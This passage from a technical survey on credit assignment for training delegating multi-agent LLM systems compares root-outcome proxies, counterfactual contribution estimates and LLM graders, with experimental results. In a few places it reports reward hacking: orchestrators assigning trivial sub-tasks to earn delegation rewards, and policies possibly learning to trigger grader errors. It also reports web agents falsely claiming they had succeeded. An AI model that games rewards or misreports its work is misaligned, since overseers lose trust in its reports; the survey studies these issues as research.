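The gap shrinks further with depth. If a sub-agent can affect the root only through its parent, its gap is the product of the gaps along the path. Suppose each of the four required sub-tasks needs four smaller ones, and the policy solves each smaller one 80% of the time. The root then succeeds only if all 16 smaller ones do, so the gap for any one of them is $0.8^{15}$, or about 0.035.

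A capable parent has a similar effect to a redundant sub-agent. In run 1 the main agent found the yard without B's help, which is good behaviour, but it meant that B's failure did not affect the outcome. The better a parent becomes at making up for bad reports, the less the agents that write them can learn from the proxy.

A small gap is not a defect if the goal is only to improve the root tasks as they stand. Raising one sub-agent's success rate from 80% to 90% would add about 5 percentage points to root success in the tree with four required sub-tasks, but only 0.4 points in the tree with three redundant ones. The proxy gives the redundant searcher a small average update because improving it would barely help. But the same policy may later have to do that search in a tree with no redundancy, and a signal from the sub-task itself would have improved it more by then.

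### Own rewards against root rewards in a crafting game

Gandhi and colleagues tested the proxy directly in TextCraft-Synth. They trained four versions of the agent for 100 steps on medium-difficulty crafting tasks. In two versions, each sub-agent earned a reward for its own sub-task, and in the other two it received the root agent's reward. One version of each kind used RAO's depth weighting, and the other weighted all trajectories equally. The table gives their success rates after training.

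| | Depths weighted equally | No depth weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent gets its own reward | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Each sub-agent gets the root's reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Own rewards added 10 percentage points over root rewards with the weighting and 14 without it. The weighting added 14 points under own rewards and 18 under root rewards, so in this experiment it mattered at least as much as the choice of signal. Root rewards with the weighting did slightly better than own rewards without it.

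The version with root rewards and no weighting follows the root gradient most literally, since the gradient formula above counts every node equally, but it came last. Depth weighting improved the result even though it changes the balance between the formula's terms and so is no longer strictly gradient-correct. One likely reason is that weighting reduces noise. Under the proxy, all the nodes of a tree share one advantage, so a single unlucky failure in a tree with 40 nodes lowers the probability of all 40 trajectories, and weighting reduces the influence of levels with many nodes. This can't be the whole explanation, because weighting also helped when each sub-agent had its own reward.

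The sub-task rewards in this comparison came from exact checks of the inventory, so the experiment shows how much worse the proxy does than a perfect signal, but not whether a judge would beat the proxy. The comparison also covered only a hundred steps. Fully trained agents in the same game reached 95% or more, so some of the difference may reflect how fast the versions learned rather than how well they would eventually perform.

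The arithmetic in the previous section suggests that a judge could do better or worse than the proxy, depending on the tree. Take a mediocre judge that accepts 70% of successful work and 30% of failed work, with random errors. At a success rate of 80%, it needs about 9 times as many attempts as an exact verifier. The proxy needs 6 times as many in the tree with four required sub-tasks, and 31 times as many in the tree with three redundant ones. Crafting resembles the required case because an item usually needs all its ingredients, which may have kept the proxy's losses small. The losses could be larger in open-ended research, where agents often run overlapping searches.

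### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K2.5 and trained only the orchestrator, the main agent that assigns the work. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, explains that they were left out of the training partly because the final answer is such a poor guide to each one's work. The training program treats a sub-agent's report like a search result, which the orchestrator reads but which is not itself rewarded.

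This keeps the root's term in the gradient formula and drops all the others. Sub-agents no longer need to be scored, and the root outcome is an accurate signal for the orchestrator because the root task is its own task. The orchestrator's updates still depend partly on the sub-agents' luck, but the sub-agents' behaviour no longer shifts during training. Moonshot also saved computation by starting with small models as sub-agents and moving to larger ones later.

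The root outcome alone did not reliably teach the orchestrator to delegate. It tended to settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The reward therefore has two extra terms:

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents. On its own it would also reward launching them pointlessly, so the second term rewards the share of sub-tasks that the sub-agents finish. An orchestrator could still earn both rewards by assigning trivial sub-tasks, much as RAO's agents did when Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the raw number of successful children. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the quality of the final result. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that by the end only the final result counts.

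A limit on "critical steps" encourages useful parallel work. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Adding a fourth sub-agent doesn't lower that count, but splitting the 40-step job into two parallel 20-step jobs lowers it to 21.

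On broad search tasks, the resulting system scored 79.0% on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. It also finished up to 4.5 times faster. These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show how freezing the sub-agents affected the results.

The ferry example shows the drawback of training only the main agent. The main agent can learn to distrust a report like B's, but B will keep naming the wrong yard with the same confidence. The policy learns nothing about searching or reporting from the sub-agents' trajectories, which may make up most of the work in an attempt. Wu and colleagues add that a mismatch can arise after training if the updated model fills both roles, because the main agent learned to work with the older version. When they trained only the main agent in their research system, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from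 72.5% to 70.4%, slightly below the 71.0% of their shared-credit baseline.

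## Estimating one node's contribution from root outcomes

Root outcomes can also yield a separate score for each node. The training program calculates a node's contribution by taking the root task's success rate given what the node returned and subtracting what the rate would be if the node had returned something else, or nothing.

In the ferry example, suppose that only sub-agent B's report varies and the other three are fixed. As before, suppose the main agent answers correctly 50% of the time after a confident wrong report about the yard and 80% of the time after an honest admission of failure. Suppose it also answers correctly 95% of the time after a correct report. If the policy writes a confident wrong report 40% of the time, admits failure 20% of the time and writes a correct report 40% of the time, the main agent's average success rate is 74%. Without B, the main agent would have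 looked for the yard itself and succeeded 85% of the time.

| What B returns | Root success | Compared with a fresh report from the same policy | Compared with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right yard | 95% | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| An admission of failure | 80% | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| The wrong yard, stated with confidence | 50% | −0.24 | −0.35 |

Ben-Gal and Tong use "retention" for the comparison with a fresh report and "removal" for the comparison with no report. The two columns differ by 0.11 in every row, so they rank the reports identically. Retention contributions average zero over the reports that the policy writes, but removal contributions average −0.11 here, so launching B did more harm than good on average. Removal works only if the system can run without the agent, so it cannot score the main agent, whereas retention can score any node.

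Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace both comparisons to earlier methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning. Difference rewards, from 2001, subtract from the team's reward what it would have earned if the agent had taken a fixed default action. COMA, from 2018, trains a critic (a model that predicts reward) and averages its predictions over every action the agent could have taken. This average is practical to compute when an agent has only a few possible actions. A language-model agent's action is a whole message, and a program can sample alternative messages but cannot list them all.

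### Two agents and a router

Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate contribution with the router described earlier, which submits agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's answer otherwise. The retention column below also assumes that agent 1 is right half the time.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | System's average reward | Agent 1's reward for being picked | Agent 1's removal contribution | Agent 1's retention contribution |
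|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the third row, the system earns 0.2 because the router submits agent 2's right answer only 20% of the time. Without agent 1, the router would always submit that answer and the system would earn 1, so agent 1's removal contribution is −0.8. A reward for being picked gives agent 1 nothing in this row, although its wrong answer lowered the system's reward.

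For retention, a fresh answer from agent 1 would be right half the time. If agent 2 is right, the system would earn 1 when agent 1 is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, an average of 0.6. Agent 1 therefore scores 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 for a right answer and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for a wrong one. Under either definition, agent 1 scores 0.8 more for a right answer than for a wrong one, whatever agent 2 did.

### Why one number per agent is not enough

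A team's value is not always the sum of fixed worths assigned to its members. Suppose one sub-agent finds the ferry's name and another finds a list of ships and their builders, sorted by name. The two results answer the question together, but neither answers it alone. Each sub-agent's worth would have to be 0, because it achieves nothing alone, yet the two worths would have to add up to 1, because the team succeeds.

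Ben-Gal and Tong prove that agents have fixed worths only if no agent's presence changes what another agent adds. The list of builders fails this condition because it adds 0 to an empty team and 1 to a team that already has the name.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, reduces this to one number by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. The name and the list would get 1/2 each. Three searches, any one of which is enough, would get 1/3 each, even though removing one would not change the outcome. Computing the value exactly requires the worth of every possible group, and nine agents can form 512 groups.

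But a training signal doesn't need to divide the reward fairly. Ben-Gal and Tong show that every retention contribution gives the correct average update, whichever other agents' outputs it holds fixed, and that a Shapley average of these contributions does too. They can guarantee this for a removal contribution only when it compares the full team with the team without that one agent. Other removal contributions compare two reduced teams, neither of which is the system being trained.

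### The same average update with less noise

The guarantee follows from the earlier lemma that subtracting a baseline leaves a node's average update unchanged, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what that node wrote. In an execution tree, the baseline for B may use the reports of sub-agents that ran alongside B. The baseline may not use anything that happened after the main agent read B's report, such as the findings of a sub-agent launched to check it, because these later events depend on what B wrote.

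A contribution signal therefore cannot give training a better average direction than the root outcome does; it can only reduce noise. Under a shared reward, an agent whose output has no effect still gets credit when the team succeeds, but it gets that credit whatever it writes, so its updates average to zero. The undeserved credit slows learning without biasing it. This qualifies a common argument for contribution signals, also made by Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, that such credit can encourage free-riding. Their own theorem also shows no difference in the average update.

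Whether a contribution signal does reduce noise depends on Ben-Gal and Tong's three-part split of an update's variance, introduced earlier:

$$\text{noise}=\text{floor}+\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(\beta-\beta^{*})^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\zeta^2\right]$$

Here $w$ is the squared size of the gradient term, $\beta$ is the baseline the signal subtracts, $\beta^{*}$ is the best possible baseline, and $\zeta$ is any remaining randomness, such as the router's draw or errors in estimating the contribution. The floor is the same for every signal of this form.

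The two-agent system shows that removal can make the middle term, the mismatch, worse. Suppose that agent 2 is also right half the time. The best baseline for agent 1 is then 0.6 when agent 2 is right and 0.4 when agent 2 is wrong. The average reward, 0.5, misses this baseline by 0.1 in both cases. Removal instead subtracts the reward agent 2 would earn alone, which is 1 or 0. Because the router mostly ignores agent 2, this overcorrects. It misses the best baseline by 0.4, which makes the mismatch term 16 times as large as with the average reward.

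Even a perfect contribution signal leaves some of the noise that matters for learning a sub-task. In the earlier tree with three redundant searches that each succeed 80% of the time, a search's contribution is zero in the 96% of attempts where another search succeeds, and depends on its own result only in the other 4%. Under the same rough assumptions as before, learning the sub-task from exact retention contributions takes 25 times (1/0.04) as many attempts as learning it from an exact verifier. In general, this multiple is one divided by the gap between the root outcome's hit rate and its false-acceptance rate.

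| Sub-tasks | Each solved | Attempts needed with the root outcome | Attempts needed with exact contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, all required | 80% | 6 times | 2 times |
| Four, all required | 20% | 156 times | 125 times |
| Three, any one suffices | 80% | 31 times | 25 times |
| Three, any one suffices | 20% | 4 times | 1.6 times |

Contribution signals remove the noise from other agents' luck. This helps most when the node often decides the outcome, since removing noise doesn't increase the influence of a node that rarely does.

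### Three agents and nine agents

Ben-Gal and Tong ran experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using routed agents built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training used a grade only for the answer that the router picked. To estimate the grade another agent would have received, their first estimator takes the results from attempts in which the router picked that agent and divides them by the probability of that pick.

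With three agents and a trained router, the exact removal contribution had 37% of the noise of shared reward, but computing it required grading every answer. The estimate had 1.9 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 15.4 times later, when the router was confident and some agents' chances of being picked were tiny. A second estimator avoids dividing by those chances by predicting whether an answer is right from the share of other answers to the same problem that give the same number. Its noise was 73% of shared reward's, but the earlier three-agent training results showed no benefit from it.

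The router picked among nine agents at random, so each agent's probability of being picked stayed at 1/9. Ben-Gal and Tong trained copies of an agent inside the same team, with the same starting weights and rewards but different training signals. Across three learning rates, the copy trained on its estimated removal contribution finished ahead of the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With each signal at its best learning rate, the lead was 5.5 percentage points, though the confidence interval was 0.1 to 20 points.

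So lower noise can speed up learning in large teams. But these nine agents never read each other's work. With delegation, a parent reads each report and may act on it, so estimating a node's contribution usually means rerunning part of the attempt.

### Re-running from a shared point

Chen and colleagues' C3 is the most direct method. It returns to the point just before an agent wrote a message, samples several alternative messages, and runs the rest of the system to the end after each one. An alternative's advantage is its average root reward minus the average root reward of the other alternatives.

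C3 was tested on a two-agent system in which one agent plans and the other writes the solution. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions per plan, a total of 10 messages. The comparison methods sampled eight independent attempts, each with a plan and a solution, for a total of 16. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, with solutions limited to 512 tokens, the system trained with C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when trained on a shared score and 69.3% when trained with a learned critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 gained only 2.3 points over the untrained model, averaged over four benchmarks, and the critic gained 1.2.

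The method works less well in long chains. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the first message, continued each one four times, and checked whether two halves of the data ranked the alternatives the same way. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It fell mainly because the first message hardly affected the final answer in the longer chains, although noise also roughly doubled from the shortest chain to the longest.

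*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which applies a similar idea to the steps of a single search agent. Its trees consist of alternative continuations, not of agents and sub-agents. The program runs a few complete attempts, picks random steps in each, and continues from those steps again. A branch that starts at a random step takes about half as much computation as a complete attempt, on average, so two complete attempts with two extra branches each give six attempts for the computation of four. Within one tree, the steps that all branches share receive positive and negative advantages that largely cancel, so most of the credit falls on the steps that differ.

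At that budget, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 36.8% on questions that take several searches, compared with 31.8% after training on four independent attempts. Comparing all six attempts as one group, without the comparison inside each tree, gave 33.8%. So about two of the five points came from having more attempts, and the other three came from also comparing branches within each tree. Training collapsed when it used only the comparison inside each tree, because three attempts per tree gave too noisy a baseline. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes two later methods that choose branch points more selectively, favouring steps where the policy is uncertain about what to do next.

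### Changing or removing one part

A program can also edit the plan instead of sampling a new message. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator that writes a full plan, giving each agent's duty, its model size, and the other agents whose output it will read. After running the plan, the training program deletes one link between agents, replaces one specific duty with a generic one, or assigns one agent a smaller model. It then re-runs only the agents affected by the change, reuses the stored outputs of the others, and applies the difference in reward only to the edited words.

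These comparisons added 21.6% to the tokens used in training. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points on three benchmarks. The agents also used 10% to 32% fewer tokens after training, but the reward encouraged lower token use too. Doubling the weight on the comparisons lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. COLLATOR scores the orchestrator's choices, such as whether an agent needed a large model, and doesn't train the agents that carry out the plan.

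CCPO, a method from Li and colleagues, estimates an agent's contribution by removing that agent altogether. One agent, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and another, the Solver, reads it and answers. The Solver also answers alone, and the Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward alone. The Solver's contribution can't be estimated this way, because without the Solver there is no answer.

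CCPO beat shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models in the main comparison. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and one model scored 45.0% on the AMC23 competition problems with CCPO and 57.5% with shared reward. CCPO also used more computation than shared reward, so the small gains on MATH500 are weak evidence that the credit itself helped.

Chen, Sun and colleagues object that removing an agent's message gives a biased estimate of its contribution, because the deletion changes what every later agent reads. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that removing one agent from the full team leaves the average update correct. Both are right, because the bias is a constant offset, 0.11 in the ferry table. It does not affect each agent's average update, but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to compare agents.

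### Estimating without new rewards

Each re-run requires another check of the final answer, which can take a lot of time or compute. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids new checks for teams that act in a fixed order. It fits a regression that predicts the team's reward from what each agent did, then samples alternative actions and continuations from the agents' policies and scores them with the regression. By the paper's count, C3 would need 192 extra reward checks for a batch of 12 attempts by four agents, with four continuations each, while COSAC needs none.

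In a simulated game with ten agents and a fixed number of reward checks, COSAC fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.102, compared with 0.125 for shared reward and 0.273 for C3, which used many of its checks on re-runs. With two agents, shared reward did best.

The basic regression gives every action a fixed value and adds the values up, which fails when agents interact. In a game where the reward depended only on whether two agents' choices were both odd or both even, the regression explained 18% of the variation in reward. Adding a term for each pair of choices raised this to 64%.

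Free text also has to be sorted into categories before a regression can use it. For a four-agent coding team, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped each agent's outputs by similarity. COSAC reduced the shortfall in reward during training by 61% relative to shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the reduction was 24%.

### Where these estimates break down

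Re-running takes more compute in a delegation tree than in a two-agent chain. Suppose a main agent launches four sub-agents in parallel, and each sub-agent's work takes one unit of compute, as does the main agent's work after it reads the reports. The attempt takes 5 units. Re-running one sub-agent and everything after it takes 2, so re-running each of the four twice takes 16. Each attempt then takes about four times as much compute, while even knowing the contributions exactly would only cut the number of attempts from 6 to 2 in the tree where all four sub-tasks are required. The method is worth the extra compute only if the re-runs also serve as training data, as they do in C3 and Tree-GRPO.

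A fair re-run also has to start from the same situation. Chen, Sun and colleagues guarantee this only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and stored memory, or if the program can redraw the missing parts from their true distribution. Restoring the text won't undo an email a sub-agent has sent or an edit it has made to a shared file.

A program also can't always work out a node's contribution from old logs. Zhang proves in the survey of credit assignment that text records can leave even the sign of a contribution unknown. Suppose an archive site is down half the time, a sub-agent uses a printed index whenever the site is down and uses the site otherwise, and every attempt succeeds. The logs would look the same in two cases that favor different choices. In the first, the index would always have worked, so using it is better. In the second,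 the site's outages never affected the page that mattered and the index is incomplete when the site is up, so using the site is better.

Some of these methods work poorly when sub-tasks change from one attempt to the next. A regression like COSAC's needs agents with stable roles, but a sub-task such as "find the company's fleet list" may occur in only one attempt. Re-running B's exact sub-task several times avoids this problem because it creates the matched comparison group that sub-tasks otherwise lack.

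Like the plain root outcome, these methods give no signal when every attempt fails. If the root success rate is 1% and two alternatives get four continuations each, all eight continuations fail 92% of the time. Ties are common on easier problems too. In the two-agent chain, Chen, Sun and colleagues could compare the two halves' rankings in only 326 of 500 groups. If the main agent always gets the ferry question wrong, A's correct report and B's false one get the same score, and only a judge that reads the reports can tell them apart.

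## Asking a language model to grade each sub-task

An LLM grader is a general language model, not specially trained for grading, that a training program prompts to score a piece of work. It reads what the sub-agent did instead of judging the work by how the whole attempt ended, so it can give A's correct report and B's false one different scores even when every attempt at the ferry question fails.

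### From transcript to reward

When a sub-agent finishes, the program assembles a prompt for the grader. The prompt contains the grading instructions, the sub-task as the parent worded it, the sub-agent's answer and usually a transcript of its actions and their results. Some prompts also include source material or a reference answer.

A grader can be more accurate when it sees a record of the whole attempt instead of only the end state. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts at smartphone tasks, had people label each one a success or a failure, and compared the labels with graders' verdicts. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 83.8% of the time when it saw only the final screenshot, and 90.8% when it saw 48 screenshots from across the attempt.

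In RAO, the grader returns a brief reason and a true-or-false flag. The flag becomes the node's success signal, 1 or 0, and the reason doesn't affect the reward. On Oolong-Real, where $\lambda$ is 0.4, the flag also changes the parent's reward by 0.4 divided by the number of children. Lyu and colleagues object that such a binary signal is coarse, because a clean solution and a barely adequate one both get a 1.

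The difficulty of grading depends mostly on whether the grader has a reference answer. On DeepDive, the root-task grader receives the true answer and only has to decide whether the agent's answer matches it, ignoring differences in format. The sub-task grader has no true answer, so it has to decide for itself whether the sub-agent was right. Zhou and colleagues found that models grading without a reference answer reject many correct answers to hard problems.

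Oolong-Real falls between the two. The grader has no reference answer, but Gandhi and colleagues instruct it to read the source text carefully, so it can redo the sub-agent's work. This is practical because the passages are short: the agents' instructions suggest chunks of about 32,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini would probably be a much weaker grader for a sub-agent that had to cover a whole transcript, since it scores only 0.35 on whole Oolong-Real questions, barely more than the 0.32 of the agent it helped to train.

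### Right answers that score zero

Both of RAO's sub-task graders can give a correct answer a 0 because of how the sub-agent reached it. The Oolong-Real grader does this when the sub-agent used text matching instead of reading, and the DeepDive grader does it when the sub-agent delegated pointlessly.

The Oolong-Real rule exists because text matching can give the right answer by luck. If the sub-task is to count how often the players cast a certain spell, counting mentions of the spell's name also includes the times they only discuss it. The two counts may agree on one passage, and rewarding that answer would teach a method that fails on the next. The single agents in the same experiment came to rely on text matching, which was fast but inaccurate, because their context window in training was too small for the whole document.

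But the rule also rejects text matching where it is appropriate, such as for checking whether a name appears in a passage. If one correct answer in six came from text matching, a grader that applied the rule perfectly would accept only 83% of the correct answers. The rule also commits the policy to a method that uses far more tokens. On questions where both kinds of agent scored above zero, the recursive agents used about 325,000 tokens per question and the single agents about 15,000.

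The DeepDive rule targets agents that delegate without doing anything useful. Without it, an agent could forward its whole task to a child, return the child's answer and receive the same score of 1 as the child that did the searching, and the agent above it could do the same. Gandhi and colleagues also tell the grader to ignore small changes of wording and to fail sub-agents that waste launches trying to delegate past the depth limit.

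This rule is harder to apply than the one for Oolong-Real. A sub-agent's code shows whether it used text matching, but the DeepDive grader must decide whether the delegation was "useful and efficient", and careful readers could disagree about that. A sub-agent that delegated clumsily but then searched well and found the right answer may get a 0, which discourages the good searching along with the clumsy delegation. A grader could instead return separate flags for the answer and the method, so that the designer could decide how much a bad method should lower the score.

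### What the two experiments compared

The Oolong-Real experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 650 questions. The recursive agent averaged 0.320 against the single agent's 0.203, and it led at every document length, including the longest group, at around 175,000 tokens (0.249 against 0.129).

The DeepDive success rates of 40% and 24%, measured with a 4-billion-parameter model, come from only 50 held-out tasks, or 20 correct answers against 12. If we treat the results as two independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −2 to +34 percentage points. The real uncertainty may be smaller because both agents answered the same questions.

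Neither experiment isolates the effect of the grader, because the recursive agents differed from the single agents in other ways. They could delegate, took many more steps (121 against 5 on the DeepDive questions that both solved) and, on Oolong-Real, had different instructions about text matching. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the Oolong-Real result. When Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent 25 attempts per question and counted only the best one, it used about three times as many steps as the recursive agent but scored only 0.291.

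Measuring what the grader adds would require training the same recursive agents with the root outcome as every sub-agent's signal. Gandhi and colleagues made that comparison only in the crafting game, with exact checks instead of a grader, so we don't know whether GPT-5-mini's verdicts were a better or worse training signal than the root outcome.

### Judging whether a sub-task is finished

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the verdicts of 12 LLM graders with experts' labels for 1,302 attempts at web tasks. No grader had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures. The most precise grader, based on GPT-4o, accepted 83% of the successful attempts.

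Those graders used models from early 2025 or before, and later results are better. The closest to grading sub-tasks come from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divided 305 desktop-computer tasks into about nine sub-goals each, with each sub-goal dependent on the ones before it. People labelled every step of an agent's attempt, and a grader then read the whole attempt, often hundreds of screenshots, and labelled the steps too. The best grader, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged whether the agent had completed a sub-goal with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator working independently.

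Graders also do well when they have written criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, a grader agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the individual criteria across 100 attempts. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives graders notes on what each sub-goal requires and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 per sub-goal, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These values are somewhat inflated because ambiguous cases count as agreement.

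A policy's own sub-tasks are less clear than those in OSWorld-Pro, where people removed unclear tasks and corrected the sub-goals before grading. No one does this for a sub-task that an agent has just written. If the sub-task is "Find out where the ferry was built" and it is unclear whether the parent wanted a city or a shipyard, a grader can't reliably judge whether the sub-agent has finished.

### Judging how well the work was done

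Graders do worse on questions about the work itself. In OSWorld-Pro, they also had to label whether each step made progress and whether the sub-goal was possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues scored these labels with macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" labels equally, however common each is.

| Question | GPT-5.6-Sol | Second human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal is this step for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
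| Is the sub-goal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the sub-goal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

More reasoning made the grader, GPT-5.6-Sol, worse at recognising impossible sub-goals. It called the sub-goal impossible in 9.7% of cases without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while people did so in 15.3%. This matters for delegation because a parent often requests things that may not exist.

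*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) shows a similar split when agents explain how parts of a neural network work. Graders and people agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on the accuracy of the explanation and 0.75 on its description of the mechanism, but only 0.48 on whether the agent's plan to test the explanation was sound. The human annotators also agreed with each other less about the plan. The DeepDive rule about useful delegation depends on the kind of judgment where agreement was lower.

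Research proposals are even harder to grade. To build *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores from confident raters. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

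A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had put in much effort. The reader roughly estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently had no web search. More effort might therefore raise both figures. For now, a grader's scores would be close to random for a sub-task such as "suggest the most promising approach", but might be fairly accurate for "find the ferry's name".

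### Training on a grader's verdicts

A grader that often agrees with people may still train an agent poorly. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent four times on the same set of easy tasks, changing only the source of the reward. One source was a rule-based checker and the other three were LLM graders. The false-acceptance rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and hit rates they measured on 205 attempts by other agents.

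| Source of the reward | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | Gap | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 87% | 1% | 0.86 | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 9% | 0.85 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94% | 14% | 0.79 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 3% | 0.73 | 42.6% |

Training on GPT-5-mini's verdicts led to a success rate 9 points lower than training on the checker's. If the errors were random, GPT-5-mini's verdicts should have worked almost as well, because the gap between the two rates would set the size of the average update. False acceptances add a lot of noise while most attempts still fail, which may explain part of the difference. The errors may also not have been random, in which case the policy could have learned to cause them. The comparison also favours the checker, because the same checker measured success after training, and it rejects 13% of the attempts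 that people accept.

GPT-5.2 did better than Qwen despite its smaller gap, which would fit with false acceptances doing more harm than missed successes. But this ranking compares each run's best checkpoint. At the final checkpoint, the two tied on the full set of tasks.

A designer can trade one kind of error for the other by combining graders. Wang, Gu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with six grading methods and counted the votes. Accepting an attempt when at least three methods approved gave a hit rate of 93% and a false-acceptance rate of about 12%. Requiring five approvals cut the false-acceptance rate to about 4% but also lowered the hit rate to 67%. Combining the methods this way requires six gradings per node instead of one.

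### Claims, length and model family

A transcript contains the agent's commentary as well as evidence of what it did, and a grader may accept the commentary even when it is false. Lù and colleagues describe a web agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The grader repeated the claim and accepted the attempt. Another agent was asked to open an item in the second row of a page. It opened one in the first row but described it as being in the second. The grader had no screenshot to check, and it accepted that attempt too.

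These examples suggest giving the grader the search results and pages without the sub-agent's commentary, though they don't show whether a confident tone matters separately from the false statement itself. Leaving out the commentary would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. When Wang, Gu and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

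LLM graders are also known to favour longer chat answers. If they favour longer sub-agent reports too, training will make the reports longer. A parent delegates partly to keep its context window clear, so long reports would undo some of the benefit.

A preference for the grader's own model family would matter most if a policy graded copies of itself. RAO avoided this issue by using an OpenAI model to grade Qwen models. Wang, Gu and colleagues found no such preference on phone tasks. GPT-5-mini showed no clear leniency towards its own failed attempts, and the Qwen grader was 8.8 points less likely to accept failures from its own family. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, neither larger graders nor graders from the agent's own family agreed better with people. One of these graders, GPT-5.4, rejected far too many attempts, so a newer or larger grader still needs checking before it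 replaces an old one.

### The cost of grading every node

Lyu and colleagues counted the grader calls when they trained agents with RAO on TextWorld-Sync, a text-based cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen. Grading every sub-task took 147,800 calls, which used 634 million input tokens and 16 million output tokens. Training ran for 400 updates with 64 trees each, or 25,600 trees. Each tree therefore needed just under six calls on average, and each call used about 4,300 input tokens and 110 output tokens. Training took 13 hours, so the grader handled about three calls per second on average.

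They give no price, but the costs in OSWorld-Pro imply about \$0.20 per million input tokens for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, and \$4 for Sol, the largest. At these rates, grading the whole cooking run would cost about \$150 with Luna or \$2,900 with Sol, if their verdicts were equally short.

The cost rises with the length of the transcripts. In OSWorld-Pro, a grader read about 145,000 tokens per attempt. The same number of calls at that length would cost about \$4,300 with Luna and \$85,000 with Sol for the input alone. With the most reasoning, Luna judged 91.2% of sub-goals correctly, compared with Sol's 94.1%, at about a sixteenth of the total price. The root-task proxy adds no grading cost. Lyu and colleagues designed their own method, in which agents write rubrics for their sub-tasks, partly to reduce the number of calls.

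### Grading the four sub-agents

Suppose a grader with the DeepDive instructions sees each ferry sub-agent's transcript but has no reference answers. Suppose also that B found the wrong yard on an enthusiast's website. As before, C copied the passenger number from a search snippet, and D searched several archives without finding the fleet list.

| Sub-agent | Evidence in the transcript | Likely verdict | True node success |
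|---|---|---|---|
| A (ferry's name) | A ship register that gives the name | 1 | 1 |
| B (wrong yard) | A website that names the wrong yard | 1 | 0 |
| C (passenger count) | A search snippet with the number | 1 | 1 |
| D (no fleet list) | Several searches and no list | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the root-task proxy, the grader gives the same scores in both runs, so A keeps its credit in run 2 even though the main agent gets the final answer wrong. C also gets a 1, because nothing in the DeepDive instructions requires a sub-agent to open the page. C would probably get a 0 under a reading rule like Oolong-Real's.

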